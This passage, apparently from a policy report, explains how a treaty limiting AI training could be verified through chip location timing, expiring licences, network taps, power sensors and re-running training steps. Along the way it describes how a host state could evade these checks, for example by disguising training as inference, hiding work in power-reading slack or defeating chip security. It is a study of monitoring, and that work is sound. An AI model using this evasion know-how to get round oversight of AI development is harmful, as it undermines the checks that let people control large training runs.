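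3. The landmark checks the signature against the chip's public key and notes how long the reply took.

Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner can't prepare the answer in advance. And because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

where t is the time for the round trip and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. Light moves through optical fibre at about two thirds of that speed, which would bring the limit down to about 1,000 kilometres. A cautious verifying state would still use the larger figure, since a cheat might send the signal by radio, which travels through air at almost full speed.

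Even without cheating, a chip usually looks farther away than it is, because cables take detours, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs a moment to compute its signature. Every extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the upper limit on the chip's distance. The landmark can reduce this error by sending many requests and using the fastest reply.

Suppose a company in Singapore buys chips on condition that they stay there, and the chips must reply to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. If someone smuggles them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, no software can make them reply in less than 17 milliseconds.

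An owner can easily lengthen the delay, though, by holding the reply back. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds might come from a chip in Shenzhen, or from one in Singapore whose owner wants it to look distant. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far from one. A state that claims to have sent its chips abroad needs fast replies to a landmark in the receiving country, because slow replies to landmarks at home don't prove that the chips left.

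### Landmarks in or near a hostile state

Location reporting suits export controls, where the seller wants to know that chips are still in a friendly country and can put landmarks there. A treaty between rivals also has to cover chips inside the rival's territory, so it needs landmarks there too, or just across the border.

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is about 920 kilometres from Ulaanbaatar, the capital of Mongolia. Even over a perfectly straight fibre, a signal from Ulaanbaatar would take just over 9 milliseconds to reach Horinger and return. At the full speed of light, a signal could make a round trip to anywhere within about 1,380 kilometres of Ulaanbaatar in that time, and this area includes both Beijing and the Russian city of Irkutsk. The verifying state would learn that the chips were somewhere in Mongolia, northern China or southern Siberia.

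A landmark in Beijing would be less than half as far away. It would be safer in the verifying state's embassy than in a rented room, because the host is not legally allowed to enter an embassy without permission. But the embassy's messages would still pass through the host's network. The host could delay them all and make every chip fail the test, though it couldn't make a distant chip look close.

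A landmark at the data centre would give the tightest limit on a chip's location but be the hardest to protect. If the host moved the landmark and the chips together, the replies would be as fast as before, so other landmarks would have to check its position by the same method. Even a reply within a tenth of a millisecond leaves a radius of 15 kilometres, which could include a secret hall on the other side of town. Delay can show which country or region a chip is in, but confirming the room requires an inspector or a camera.

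A site could also pass every location check while it carried out a forbidden run.

### Nvidia's software

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, already sells products under a system of this general kind. It announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from communication delays and readings that the servers send about themselves.

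On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool was then monitoring more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that its products are where they should be, which suggests it does not consider the software sufficient.

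The use of the tool on those 100,000 chips shows that a company can run such software on a large scale, but it is poor evidence of how the software would hold up against a government with its own chip laboratories. Until the new requirement, Nvidia offered the tool to customers to help them manage their own equipment, and few of them had a reason to deceive it.

Customers have a reason to cooperate as long as Nvidia and the US government decide who gets chips. A sales executive at an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers win approval. A state that can't buy the chips anyway doesn't have this reason to cooperate.

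### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that it would require chip companies to build location verification into their chips before exporting them. A version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published that August still required a mechanism that "permits location verification".

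The wording has since become looser. In the text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the annual defence bill in June, the Commerce Department may choose among several mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another body the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
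- location checks by response time, using a "trusted landmark server"
- other mechanisms that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The department could meet the requirement without timing any signals. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, rightly objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows the date of an audit can bring the chips back for the day.

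The bill's supporters and the industry have disagreed about whether location checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia's announcement at the end of the month makes it hard to argue that basic tracking is impossible.

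The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed to attach the Act and two other bills to the defence package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text of this one.

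If the bill follows Huizenga's amendment and becomes law this winter, the Commerce Department will have about a year to issue its rule. The department would then study stronger mechanisms, but might not require them before the end of 2030. The amendment doesn't direct the department to require physical changes to the chips or a "kill switch", and it exempts chips inside the United States.

That exemption makes sense in a law against smuggling, but it would be unacceptable in a treaty because China would have to report its chips while learning nothing about American ones. Another bill in the package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban may slow Chinese AI development, but fewer of the chips in Chinese data centres would then contain anything the United States could use to locate them.

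### The chips that stay outside

Many chips will never respond to a landmark. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A smuggler has no reason to install tracking software. The new rule applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it may also fail to cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

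Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a separate security processor to older chips as an alternative to making new ones. Someone would have to attach a processor to every chip and seal the two together, which requires inspectors. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace insecure chips altogether.

Chips made in China are a bigger gap. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026) reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was already using Huawei's Ascend 950 to handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. American law cannot make Huawei build a location mechanism into these chips. Wasil and colleagues say location tracking works only if the major chip makers are part of the agreement, so Huawei would have to take part.

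Even if Huawei agreed, the United States would not trust its signatures, because a manufacturer can keep a copy of a chip's private key and use it to sign replies from a machine next to the landmark while the real chip is somewhere else. China would have the same worry about Nvidia. Neither side can rely on keys created by the other's industry, so a treaty would probably need a security processor that both sides had examined, with keys generated in front of both.

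The gap could also weaken the American law. Under Huizenga's amendment, the Commerce Department could waive the requirements if they put too heavy a burden on American companies competing with large numbers of foreign chips. Higher sales of Huawei's Ascend chips would strengthen the case for a waiver.

### Licences that run out

Offline licensing limits how much work a chip can do before its owner needs permission to continue. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number, a counter and the public key of a licensing body. The licensing body signs a short file that names the chip and grants an allowance, such as seven days of full use. The chip checks the signature, sets its counter to seven days and counts down as it works. When the counter reaches zero, the chip slows or stops until it receives another valid file.

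The method is called offline because the chip never has to contact anyone. A licence is small enough to send by email or carry in a diplomat's bag. The chip counts the work it does instead of checking the date, since an owner could set a clock back. Each licence must work only once and must replace any unused allowance instead of adding to it, or the owner could build up a reserve.

Licensing is mainly a means of enforcement and gives the verifying state no readings. But it does limit what the host can do after the last renewal. If N chips each do r useful operations a second and have an allowance of L seconds, together they can perform at most

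C = N × r × L

This formula rearranges the one for the length of a training run. The table applies it to 100,000 of the chips from the earlier examples, assuming each has a newly renewed allowance when renewals stop.

| Allowance per chip | Most operations after the last renewal | Share of the 10^26 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 1 × 10^24 | 1% |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5% |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 | 24% |
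| 29 days | 1 × 10^26 | 100% |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 310% |

If a host had 100,000 chips on weekly licences, it couldn't complete a run of 10^26 operations from scratch without a renewal, though it might finish one that was already three quarters done. With a million chips, licences could safely last just under three days at most. To enforce the limit of 10^24 operations in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, the licensing body would have to renew the licences for 100,000 chips every seven hours.

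Short licences make the system effective but risky to depend on. If a hospital's chips needed a new licence every seven hours, a dispute could shut them down within that time. So could a software fault or a thief who destroyed the signing key. A gentler design would slow chips with expired licences to, say, a tenth of full speed. They could then keep the most important services running, but 100,000 of them would need about 290 days for a run of 10^26 operations.

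### Sharing control of the licences

Whoever signs the licences has power over the other side's economy and perhaps its army. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification mechanism that is also an enforcement tool, and suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions.

Key holders enforce a licence by refusing to sign its renewal, so requiring more signatures makes it easier to stop the chips. Suppose the two rivals and three neutral states each hold a key. If a renewal needs k of the five signatures, 6 − k refusals stop the chips.

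| Signatures needed to renew | Who can keep the host's chips running | Refusals needed to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The host alone | 5 |
| 2 | The host and one other | 4 |
| 3 | The host and two others | 3 |
| 4 | The host and three others | 2 |
| 5 | Only all five together | 1 |

If renewing a licence requires everyone's approval, either rival can switch off the other's chips by refusing to sign. If it requires only one signature, the host can license itself. Requiring three of five signatures is a reasonable compromise, because neither rival can stop the chips or keep them running without help from two neutral states. The arrangement still depends heavily on which states are neutral and whether they would stay neutral if one of the rivals threatened them.

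A government has good reasons to refuse licensed chips even on these terms. It would have to trust that the chips contain no second, secret way to disable them, and China was already questioning Nvidia about possible back doors in 2025. Its rival could also shut down the chips during a war that has nothing to do with AI. If a domestic chip is available without a licence, as the Ascend 950 is in China, a government may prefer it even if it is slower. The United States would also be reluctant to let Beijing help decide whether American data centres may run. Licensing is most plausible if both sides accept it at the same time and on the same terms, and only for their largest sites. Ordinary services would stay on chips that need no licence and can't easily join a large training run.

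### As relations get worse

When talks stop, at stage 1, both methods keep working on the chips that already have them. But new chip models need new agreements about keys and allowances, which nobody is negotiating. The licensing body may be tempted to withhold renewals to force the host to resume talks. Doing so even once would give the host a strong reason to get rid of the licences.

Location reports are most useful after stage 2 because, with the inspectors gone, fast replies are the only regular evidence that declared chips are still near their declared sites. These replies become less reliable over time, since the host can now open chips and examine landmarks in private. If it extracts a chip's key, another machine can answer in the chip's place, and the replies will look normal. Licensed chips also become less reliable, because the host can look for a way to reset their counters while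 renewals are still arriving.

At stage 3 the location reports end. A landmark inside the country could go on timing the chips and storing the results, but nobody abroad would see them. Licences continue to run down. The verifying state can keep sending renewals by some other route, without knowing what the chips are doing, or it can stop, which would shut down chips that hospitals rely on along with any used for a forbidden run. An agreement could settle this in advance by making each renewal depend on a recent location check. Cutting the link would then start the countdown to shutdown automatically, and the host would know this when deciding whether to cut it.

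By stage 4 the host has a strong motive to defeat the licences, and with 100,000 chips it can destroy many while working out how. No one has shown that a counter in a chip could withstand such attacks for long. But if the host needed six months to get round a seven-day allowance, the licences would still delay a forbidden run by almost six months, longer than any physical arrangement inspectors might leave behind.

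The verifying state might also be able to tell when the delay was over, because the buildings should cool down once every licence at a site has expired, as in a sealed shutdown. If a satellite then detected heat, it would mean that the host had defeated the licences or installed chips that never needed them.

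## Recording what AI chips are used for

A chip can be in its declared building, with a valid licence, and still be training a forbidden model, so the verifying state needs a record of what the chip is used for. Baker and colleagues group the possible sources of evidence into six layers. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a state with several would still have evidence if one failed.

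| Layer | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip security features | The chip signs a record of the code and data it ran | Hard to secure; older chips may need replacing |
| 2. Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips | Hard to fit to the fastest links |
| 3. Physical sensors | Instruments measure power use and similar signals | Imprecise |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many know, and how loyal they are |
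| 5. Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Depends on how well they can lie |
| 6. National intelligence | Agencies spy on the other side | Hard for third parties to check |

Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence depend largely on people disclosing what they know. Chip features, taps and sensors record what the chips are doing, but all three have to be inside the inspected state's data centres.

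### Certificates signed by the chip

A workload certificate is an attestation about one job: which code ran, on which data, and what came out. Baker and colleagues' outline relies on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with system software that an approved party has signed. It has four steps:

1. The chip starts up and checks the signature on its system software.
2. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference (using a finished model to answer requests), and where in memory the model and the data are.
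3. The system software compares this declaration with the code and with how data move through the chip.
4. The software signs a certificate with the chip's private key.

An operator might delete an inconvenient certificate. The chip could expose this by numbering its certificates with a counter that the operator can't edit, so that a deletion would leave a gap in the sequence. Compute accounting would also help, because chip-hours not covered by any certificate would suggest that one was missing.

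Certificates could be the most precise technical method, because the software has direct access to the code and data. It would still have trouble recognising a model whose weights the operator had disguised.

The verifying state also has to trust the chip, and chip security has a mixed record. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the technologies that it and its rival AMD use to protect computations. Some products have improved. People often broke the secure boot on iPhones until the mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with outdated software. But Apple is trying to keep out the phone's owner, whereas under a treaty the chip's owner would be a government, and the manufacturer might be helping it.

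Chip makers also have commercial reasons to put speed before security, and they usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues give the example of replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each, which would cost $120 billion.

Parts of the technology are already in use. The UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software organisation. But these were willing partners, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well the chips would resist a hostile state.

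### Taps on the cables

Devices outside the chip avoid the worst of these problems. Engineers can clamp a sensor around a power cable or divert some of the light from an optical fibre without redesigning the chip. They can also build the device for security alone, from parts the verifying state trusts. However, keeping errors small could take one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices.

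A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. In Baker and colleagues' version, taps keep a random sample of the traffic between servers or chips. The verifying state works out what traffic the declared job should have produced, partly by re-running pieces of that job, and compares the result with the sample.

The volume of data makes recording difficult. A link between servers carries about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between chips are roughly ten times as fast and often proprietary, so tapping them would require modifying some of the most advanced equipment in the building. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but miss any data that stay inside a server. Baker and colleagues considered it an unsolved problem to prove, even from a complete record, that the chips had run only the declared program.

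The verifying state needs to know that the network tap copies traffic accurately, and the host needs to know that its models aren't leaking to the other side through the tap.

### A design for states that trust none of each other's chips

Cankaya's 2026 design tries to satisfy both sides without any processor that both trust. It puts taps on the cables connecting a group of chips with the outside world, which carry far less traffic than the links inside. Simple optical parts control what each side's equipment receives, and both sides can inspect them. The design works as follows:

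1. A device made by the verifying state receives the traffic, cuts it into slices and computes a hash of each.
2. The device sends out only the hashes. A glass splitter gives the host a copy of everything it sends.
3. The host recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that nothing else has left the building.
4. The host keeps the traffic itself and writes a list of what each slice contains.
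5. Later, the verifying state picks hashes at random. The host must bring the matching records to a sealed room in the data centre, where computers belonging to each side and to a third party re-run the work and release only an agreed answer.

If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the host fails the check. If the re-run gives a different result, the host may have lied about the job or there may be a technical fault. If the outputs of the computers in the room don't all match, the computers release nothing and the two sides investigate.

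The sampling arithmetic is the same as for counting chips. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however large the site.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues specify the tap in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). Their device would also rewrite the parts of each data packet where a host might hide a message, using random numbers that both sides help generate. They expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a little for parts.

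These taps are meant to stop the host from getting the results of secret work out of the building, not to prevent the work itself. Cankaya thinks engineers could realistically keep hidden channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations in the power line, below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, sending out a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years.

But a host that has expelled the inspectors can carry the model out on a drive. The verifying state could reduce this risk in advance by making the host periodically fill the chips' memory with random data, which would erase a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that overwriting a group of chips would take tens of minutes for its working memory and hours for its solid-state drives.

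The design suits inference better than training. Inference produces a steady exchange of requests and answers across the boundary, while the chips in a training run mostly send data to one another. Cankaya proposes starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready. This would leave a large gap in the verification of a treaty that limits training.

False alarms are another problem. A reader who commented on the draft argued that a cheat could hide among innocent mismatches until the verifying state grew used to dismissing them. Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch doesn't reveal its cause and wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate one, but the draft doesn't describe a procedure.

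### Why total power use says little

Every operation uses energy, so in principle a power meter could show whether a chip did more work than its owner declared. But the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. It ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an operation on 8-bit numbers to 19.5 for one on 32-bit numbers. Even for 16-bit numbers alone, it varied by a factor of two, mostly because some values take more energy to multiply than others.

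The verifying state therefore has to accept a range of readings as honest, and the host can use the slack for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues derive the largest amount that the energy reading can't rule out:

H = [D × (r_high − r_low) + E] / r_hidden

H is the number of hidden operations, and D is the number of declared ones. Each declared operation could have used between r_low and r_high of energy. E is the uncertainty about the energy the machine uses for everything else, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

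The worst case occurs when declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Hidden work could then reach 1.16 times what the chip could do in the whole period at its declared 16-bit precision, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. At higher levels of declared work, only the chip's remaining free time limits hidden work, and the meter doesn't lower that limit further.

That case is pessimistic because it assumes that hidden operations use as little energy as multiplying zeros, which would train nothing. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that could hide at least 41% of capacity. Under the strictest extra conditions, including the ability to re-run the declared work at a known operating point, the upper limit on hidden capacity fell to 5.9%. The table applies these shares to 100,000 of the chips from the earlier examples, each running at a full speed of 10^15 operations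 a second, and assumes that every hidden operation contributes to the forbidden run.

| Evidence | Hidden share of capacity | Time to 10^26 hidden operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings, theoretical worst case | 1.16 | 10 days |
| Power readings, constructed schedule | At least 0.41 | 28 days or less |
| Power readings with the strictest extra conditions | 0.059 | 6.5 months |

A meter alone would barely slow a cheater with that many chips. The results also apply only if nobody can falsify the meter's readings. Kimpson and colleagues measured energy in the laboratory with the A100's built-in counter, so an external meter would still need testing.

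### Recognising work by its electrical pattern

Moment-to-moment changes in a chip's electricity use reveal more about what the chip is doing than the total does, because the repeated steps of a training run produce a regular pattern.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a current probe to record 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not learned from. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and an improved detector caught at least 99% of the training in three of them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that this detector caught 48% to 88% of the training disguised in the fourth way, and that a second test, which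 looked for each adjustment of the model, raised this to at least 98%.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari detected training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but caught only 43% of it when it was disguised in one particular way. They used readings from the chips themselves, which a hostile operator might falsify.

These detectors may fail against a disguise that nobody has thought of. Kimpson tried the reverse approach, which Scher and Thiergart had described earlier. The verifying state records the declared work while it has access to the chips and later treats anything that looks different as suspicious, so the software needs no examples of cheating.

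Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and collected 23.4 hours of recordings. On the test day, the chip ran declared inference interrupted by short bursts of hidden training. The detection software caught all 188 bursts that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of it spent idling.

That is a strong result for one chip and a very small model, but at the same rate, 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A forbidden run needs many chips, so the verifying state could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands at once, but Kimpson did not test groups of chips.

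An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. The software was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared non-AI work, so a host that forgot to declare a weather simulation would appear to be cheating.

The method depends on good reference recordings. If they leave out some of the declared work, the software will usually raise constant alarms when that work runs, and the verifying state will notice the problem. But if the host manages to train a model during the recordings, the software may later fail to flag hidden training. Inspectors therefore have to control the recording session. Kimpson also recommends occasionally testing the monitor with work it should flag.

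One power meter for a whole building would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that software could pick out training hidden among declared inference. Training makes power use rise and fall in a steady rhythm, which inference lacks even when it varies the power more. Nobody has yet shown that this method works at a real site where the operator is trying to hide the rhythm.

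### What engineers have built since 2025

When Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025, most of these devices were only ideas. Sensors have advanced furthest since then.

| Device | Missing in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip certificates | Well-tested secure chips; software that checks a job despite disguises | Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November that trustworthy monitoring software on the chip did not yet exist |
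| Network taps | Suitable taps; a way to match their data with declared work | A detailed specification, and a pilot on one rack of chips |
| Physical sensors | Suitable sensors; tamper-proof enclosures; predictions of each job's power use | Successful laboratory tests on single chips |

The pilot belongs to Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted Kimpson's H200. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the pilot combines network taps with software for re-running AI work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Both projects were still under way when Amodo described them.

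Much of Cankaya's design is still unbuilt. No one has made the packet-rewriting device in the hard-wired form that a treaty would probably need. Engineers haven't settled how to install the taps securely or power them. They also don't know exactly what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, and the cost estimate depends on this.

### How each device fares as relations worsen

A device that has to transmit its readings is more vulnerable than one that can store them. Taps need a working link because a hash commits the host to a record only once the hash reaches the verifying state. Sensors can work without a link, and Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could read their logs on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Chips can also store certificates for later collection.

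| Device | Must it transmit? | Who maintains it? | How could the host stop it? | Would the gap show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip certificates | No | Whoever supplies the system software | Switch off the chip or defeat its security | Yes if certificates are numbered, unless the host has broken the chip |
| Network taps | Yes | The verifying state's technicians | Disconnect the tap or route data around it | Disconnection shows at once; a second route might not |
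| Physical sensors | No | The verifying state's technicians | Disconnect the sensor or power the chips another way | A break in the log shows; a second power supply might not |

At stage 1, all three devices keep working, but the two sides can't approve system software for new chips or agree on how to record new kinds of work.

Cankaya's design depends on guards and cameras at the building to make sure that data can't leave by a route without taps. Once the inspectors are expelled at stage 2, that check is gone. The taps still send hashes, and the stream may look the same as before, but it covers only the traffic that the host chooses to send past them. The host also has possession of the verifying state's computers in the sealed room.

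The sensors' reference recordings also go out of date. If the host loads a new model the week after the inspectors leave, the sensors may raise constant alarms about permitted work, and nobody can make new recordings to correct them. Even unchanged work can look different from day to day. In a small test, Kimpson fitted the software to ten short samples from one inference run, and repeated this for three runs on different days. On average, the software flagged 29% of the inference recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the run the samples came from.

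At stage 3, the hashes stop arriving, and the verifying state knows immediately. Sensors could keep recording if they had enough storage. At Kimpson's sampling rate, the raw readings from one chip would take up about 35 gigabytes a day, so a sensor left alone for months would probably have to store summaries instead. Chips could also keep issuing certificates, but the host would have as much time as it wanted to try to defeat their security.

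By stage 4, the host has the devices and everything stored in them. Of the records the verifying state has already received, certificates are more useful than hashes, because the state can use them to identify a job and the chip-hours it took without further help from the host.

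## Proving from a distance how a model was trained

A developer can also use a training run's own records to support a claim about it, without admitting visitors. Either a checker repeats part of the training, or the developer sends a mathematical proof that the training happened as described. Repetition already works on models with a few billion weights, but usually someone outside the developer's control has to handle the data and the model. A proof keeps both secret, but it is still far too slow to cover an entire large run.

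### Training transcripts

In each step of training, the software calculates from a batch of data how every weight should change (the gradient). Another computer that starts with the same weights, data and code should arrive at the same new weights. A training transcript is a record complete enough to allow this. It contains:

- the data, in the order in which the model saw them
- the code and its settings
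- the random seeds, the starting numbers from which software generates its random choices
- checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals, together with the running averages that help determine the next update

A checker picks two successive checkpoints, loads the first, re-runs the training steps between them and compares the result with the second. The developer must commit to the transcript before learning which segments the checker will pick. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, can choose the segments using the next block of a public blockchain, which nobody can predict when the developer commits.

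The sampling arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks find at least one about 95% of the time, however long the run was. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks find at least one 26% of the time.

Re-running 300 segments can take a lot of computing, depending on their length. The table assumes a training run of 10^26 operations, a checker with 1,000 of the chips from the earlier examples, and a model with 405 billion weights. The weights take up about 810 gigabytes, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). The running averages would need more space.

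| Segments in the run | Space for all the checkpoints | Share of the run repeated | Time to repeat 300 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 petabytes | 30% | 2.4 years |
| 10,000 | 8 petabytes | 3% | 87 days |
| 100,000 | 81 petabytes | 0.3% | 9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 810 petabytes | 0.03% | 21 hours |

Shorter segments are quicker to check but require the developer to store more checkpoints. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed. At the end of each pass through the data, it draws segments to check, and the developer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest.

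Verifying a limit on compute takes fewer checks than verifying a rule about exactly how the developer trained the model. If a developer secretly used α times as much data as it declared, a random check of one step's data misses the excess with probability 1/α, and Q checks all miss it with probability α^−Q. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that 7 checks have a 99% chance of catching a developer that used twice the declared data. Two checks are enough if it used ten times the declared data, and 49 are needed if it used 10% more.

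### Small differences between machines

Even when nobody cheats, two computers running the same calculation often get slightly different results, because chips round their sums and rounding makes the order of addition matter. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from left to right, since each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary with the type of chip and the timing, and the differences can build up over many steps.

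As one remedy, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) lets the recalculated numbers differ a little, but requires the recorded data to match their hashes exactly. The tolerance has to be loose enough for honest developers to pass and tight enough to catch cheating.

The other remedy is to force every machine to add numbers in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues did this while training a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. It slowed training by 1.6% with short inputs and 8.2% with inputs four times as long. When each layer of a model is split across several chips, as it often is in larger runs, the repeatable settings they tested cut communication speed by at least 64%. They think purpose-written software could avoid most of that loss.

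Exact repetition also makes disputes easier to settle. In *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, an auditor repeats the training and then uses a binary search to compare hashes with the trainer's. If the hashes match halfway through the run, the first disagreement must be in the second half, so the search continues there. In a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons are enough to find the first step where the hashes differ.

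A few honestly reported segments will still fail because chips occasionally make random errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of ten million chip-hours. A treaty would need a rule for these failures, such as repeating the segment on a third machine before anyone makes an accusation.

### From proof-of-learning to the experiments of 2026

In 2021, Jia and colleagues introduced a way to verify training by re-running parts of it, which they called proof-of-learning. The developer records its batches and intermediate weights. The checker then repeats selected updates and accepts the result if the weights end up close enough to the recorded ones.

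In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to treaties. Under his proposal, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it, software on each chip would periodically save a copy of the weights and compute a hash of it. Inspectors would collect the logs from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that accounted for them. Unlike proof-of-learning alone, this ties the transcript to particular chips. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for large models and proposed checking the transcripts in a neutral cluster that both sides trusted.

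Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published proof of training data, a method that needs less computation because the checker does not have to repeat the training. For a while after training on an example, a model predicts it unusually well, so a series of checkpoints shows roughly which data the model was trained on and when. But a model may fit all the declared data as expected and still have been trained on other data. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the method could not reliably detect added data.

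The researchers' own system signs a record of every training update, takes a small mathematical fingerprint of the weights and repeats a random 1% of the updates. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. At 2 billion weights, it lengthened training by at most 19%.

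But the software that keeps the record runs on the trainer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't alter it. That may be reasonable for researchers submitting papers to a conference, the case they had in mind, but a government would have far more time and staff to defeat the software.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) improves the tolerance instead. It compares gradients rather than weights, because later operations can shrink the traces of cheating before they reach the weights, and it sets the tolerance from honest runs on different kinds of chip. None of the five kinds of cheating tested succeeded, including one in which the attacker knew the rule and stayed within the tolerance. The same attack got past proof-of-learning and proof of training data in at least one setting each. Checking added 14.3% to the computing required.

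Under fixed training settings, Su and colleagues' scheme rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. At a rate of 0.5%, an audit of 300 honest segments would still produce at least one false alarm 78% of the time. The scheme also relies on a committee with an honest majority and on the threat of losing a deposit to keep trainers honest. A state that wanted a forbidden model badly enough would probably give up the deposit.

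Re-running training steps also can't show that the code and data are what they appear to be. Baker and colleagues list tests for deceptive code and data among the unsolved problems. And someone has to load the model to repeat the steps, which is a serious obstacle between rivals.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The statement might be that a committed model resulted from a given procedure and a committed set of data. The proof takes three steps:

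1. The developer rewrites the computation as equations that link each intermediate number to earlier ones.
2. It commits to all these numbers.
3. The checker picks random points at which the equations must hold, and the developer answers with values that fit the commitments.

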